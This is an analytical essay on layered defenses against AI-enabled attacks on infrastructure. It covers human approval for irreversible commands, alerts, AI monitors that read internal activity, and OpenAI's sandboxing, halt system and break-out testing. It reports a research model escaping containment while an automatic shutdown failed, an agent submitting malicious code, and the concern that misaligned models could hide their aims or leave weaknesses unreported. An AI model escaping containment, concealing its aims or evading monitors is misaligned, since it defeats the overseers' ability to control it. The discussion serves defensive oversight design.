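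AI companies already hold similar power over defenders. Anthropic decides which organizations join Project Glasswing, and OpenAI restricts its most capable security and biology tools to vetted users. These restrictions keep dangerous tools away from some attackers, but they may also leave a small water company with weaker defenses than a large bank because a private firm gave only the bank access.

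### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

The power company could require a second person to approve any command that disconnects a large area, using equipment that the person or agent giving the command can't control. The extortionist and the misaligned agent would both have to convince someone who has no reason to agree. Without approval, the command would do nothing, just as an agent's malicious code had no effect when an open-source maintainer refused it.

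The maintainer's refusal is the best direct evidence for this measure. Approvers have to decide before they know what an action will lead to. *Deviant Machines* recommends that they check whether the action is visible, falls within the agent's assigned task and leaves a record, and whether an accountable person can challenge it. An action can pass some of these tests and still be wrong, since an agent may openly do something it has no authority to do.

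Of the seven inputs that Ozer and colleagues compared in their simulation, weak authorization had the smallest association with incidents. This result is little evidence of how well the kind of approval described here would work, because authorization in their model affects only the chance that an attack goes undetected, while a real approval step can block the action. They still recommend human approval before an agent's action can affect an outside system.

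Whether an approval step works against both human and AI intent depends on who gives the approval. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its programming agent to turn on Auto-Review, which flags risky actions and sends them to the employee for approval. This helps if the agent is misaligned and the employee is honest, but an employee who wants to do harm could approve the action. Sending the request to someone who doesn't answer to that employee would cover both cases.

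The main practical problem with human approval is the volume of requests. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, and a group of AI agents could produce that many in seconds. Reviewers who face thousands of routine requests will start approving them without reading. Companies should therefore require approval only for a few actions that are severe and hard to reverse, such as shutting down a substation or deleting backups. Some emergencies leave no time to ask, so engineers can decide in advance which automatic responses the grid may use, such as cutting off one overloaded line.

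### Alerts that reach someone who can stop the activity

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and has the power to act in time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign but didn't understand it. *Deviant Machines* connects failures like this with research on organizations whose staff gradually come to see warning signs as normal.

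Since August, OpenAI's monitoring system has paged the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff no longer need proof of danger to pause it, which should help whether an agent is misbehaving by itself or following an employee's orders.

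The new arrangement soon failed in a different way. On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had a guardian who was present and paying attention, but according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

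People couldn't read everything that monitoring on this scale covers, so some of the guardians have to be AI. OpenAI's system starts with small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and visible reasoning. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

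A guardian may share flaws with the model it watches if both learned from similar data. OpenAI's detectors read a model's internal activity, so the model's written excuses may be less likely to mislead them than a monitor that reads only text. That advantage still needs testing, and the same company trains both the detectors and the models. A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule that stops a job whenever it makes a forbidden connection. The rule doesn't rely on an AI system's judgment, so a model's arguments can't affect it.

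### What OpenAI changed after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, brings many of these measures together. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes separate protections for three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. Each job runs in a sandbox on a virtual machine, which separates it from the underlying computer, and another boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job and pages the security team.

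OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. Because it acts where models generate their output, a malicious or careless researcher can't disable it just by omitting a stop feature from their own program. This makes it much closer to neutral between human and AI intent than a monitor that looks only for misaligned models.

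OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If everybody used all the time allowed, stopping a job would take just over an hour, and the 35-second halt would account for about 1 percent of that. Faster human decisions or more automatic stops would therefore save much more time than a faster halt. The automatic stop also failed in September, so its reliability matters more than its speed.

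OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and added blocks in two independent layers before it resumed. It now has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. These attempts test the barrier directly, so they are better evidence than any comparison with burglary. But a future model may succeed where the current ones fail, and a misaligned tester might not report a weakness it has found. Human testers and outside companies would reduce the risk of weaknesses going unreported.

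Once employees begin to use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, filters and monitoring. After release, the company also has to deal with people who try to use the model for harm, and its investigators combine information from several accounts to find them. That would help against spies who split an attack into innocent-looking tasks, but it also gives a company a detailed picture of what people do with its product, including people who have done nothing wrong.

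Barriers that work regardless of intent are strongest before a model is released, when few people can use it, and weaker afterward, when many can. An offline training environment would not have stopped the extortionist, because he rents the model after its release. Both OpenAI and the power company have to deal with him, and the power company can't assume that OpenAI's improvements protect it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers won't pay for this, but that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. Monitoring would add about 5 percent to the total if OpenAI monitored a quarter of its computing, and 20 percent if it monitored all of it. The company also accepted delays to its research. The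 organization that creates the risk is therefore paying for at least part of the protection, which is fairer than leaving targets such as Hugging Face to pay for all of it.

OpenAI is a less independent approver. An internal safety group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both belong to the organization that wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies document their safety arguments before continuing an advanced training run. The company says it hopes to achieve full safety cases of the kind used in aviation. Outside reviewers could use such documents to challenge a decision if they see them before the training run and have the authority to delay it.

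### Measures aimed at one source of intent

Account bans and prompt filters mainly address misuse. A ban removes a person who has used a model to attack somebody, but the company has no reason to ban an honest customer whose agent is misaligned. A filter on users' requests would not have helped in the earlier example either, because the research firm asked only for a long computation. Alignment training mainly addresses misalignment. A well-aligned model may also refuse to help an extortionist, but only if it recognizes what he is doing.

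Open-weights models weaken measures against misuse more than other measures, because the developer no longer controls access. If the extortionist uses one, the power company can still fix its software, limit its passwords and require approval for dangerous commands. These defenses don't depend on knowing which model an attacker uses, so the spread of open-weights models is a reason to spend more on these defenses. It is a weaker reason to ban the models, because defenders use them too, as Hugging Face did in its investigation.

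Developers could still be right to give alignment training priority. A security improvement at one power company protects that company, while training a model not to break into power companies protects all of them, including those with no security staff. Training also avoids displacement, where an agent blocked at one target may move to another, because an agent with no inclination to break in has no reason to look for other targets. And training might keep working as models become more capable, whereas a barrier that stops today's model may not stop next year's.

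This argument is strong only if the training works, which developers can't yet confirm. The power company can't retrain anyone's model, and OpenAI can't replace the power company's control system, so neither has to decide which approach the other should take.

Bans and filters offer a more modest benefit. They are cheap and quick to apply, and they work against the many people who would misuse a convenient service but wouldn't go to the trouble of running their own model. A determined group may go elsewhere, but fewer casual attackers would leave investigators more time for determined ones.

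Measures that work only against people or only against AI can further reduce the risk left by measures that work against both. Suppose people and misaligned agents each account for half of the risk to the power grid. A barrier that halves every attacker's chance of success leaves 50 percent of the risk. Training that prevents 80 percent of attacks by misaligned agents, but has no effect on people, leaves 60 percent. Together they leave 30 percent, provided the agents that still attack are no better at getting through the barrier than the agents that training stopped. They may be better, because an agent that can hide its aims during training may also be unusually good at defeating barriers.
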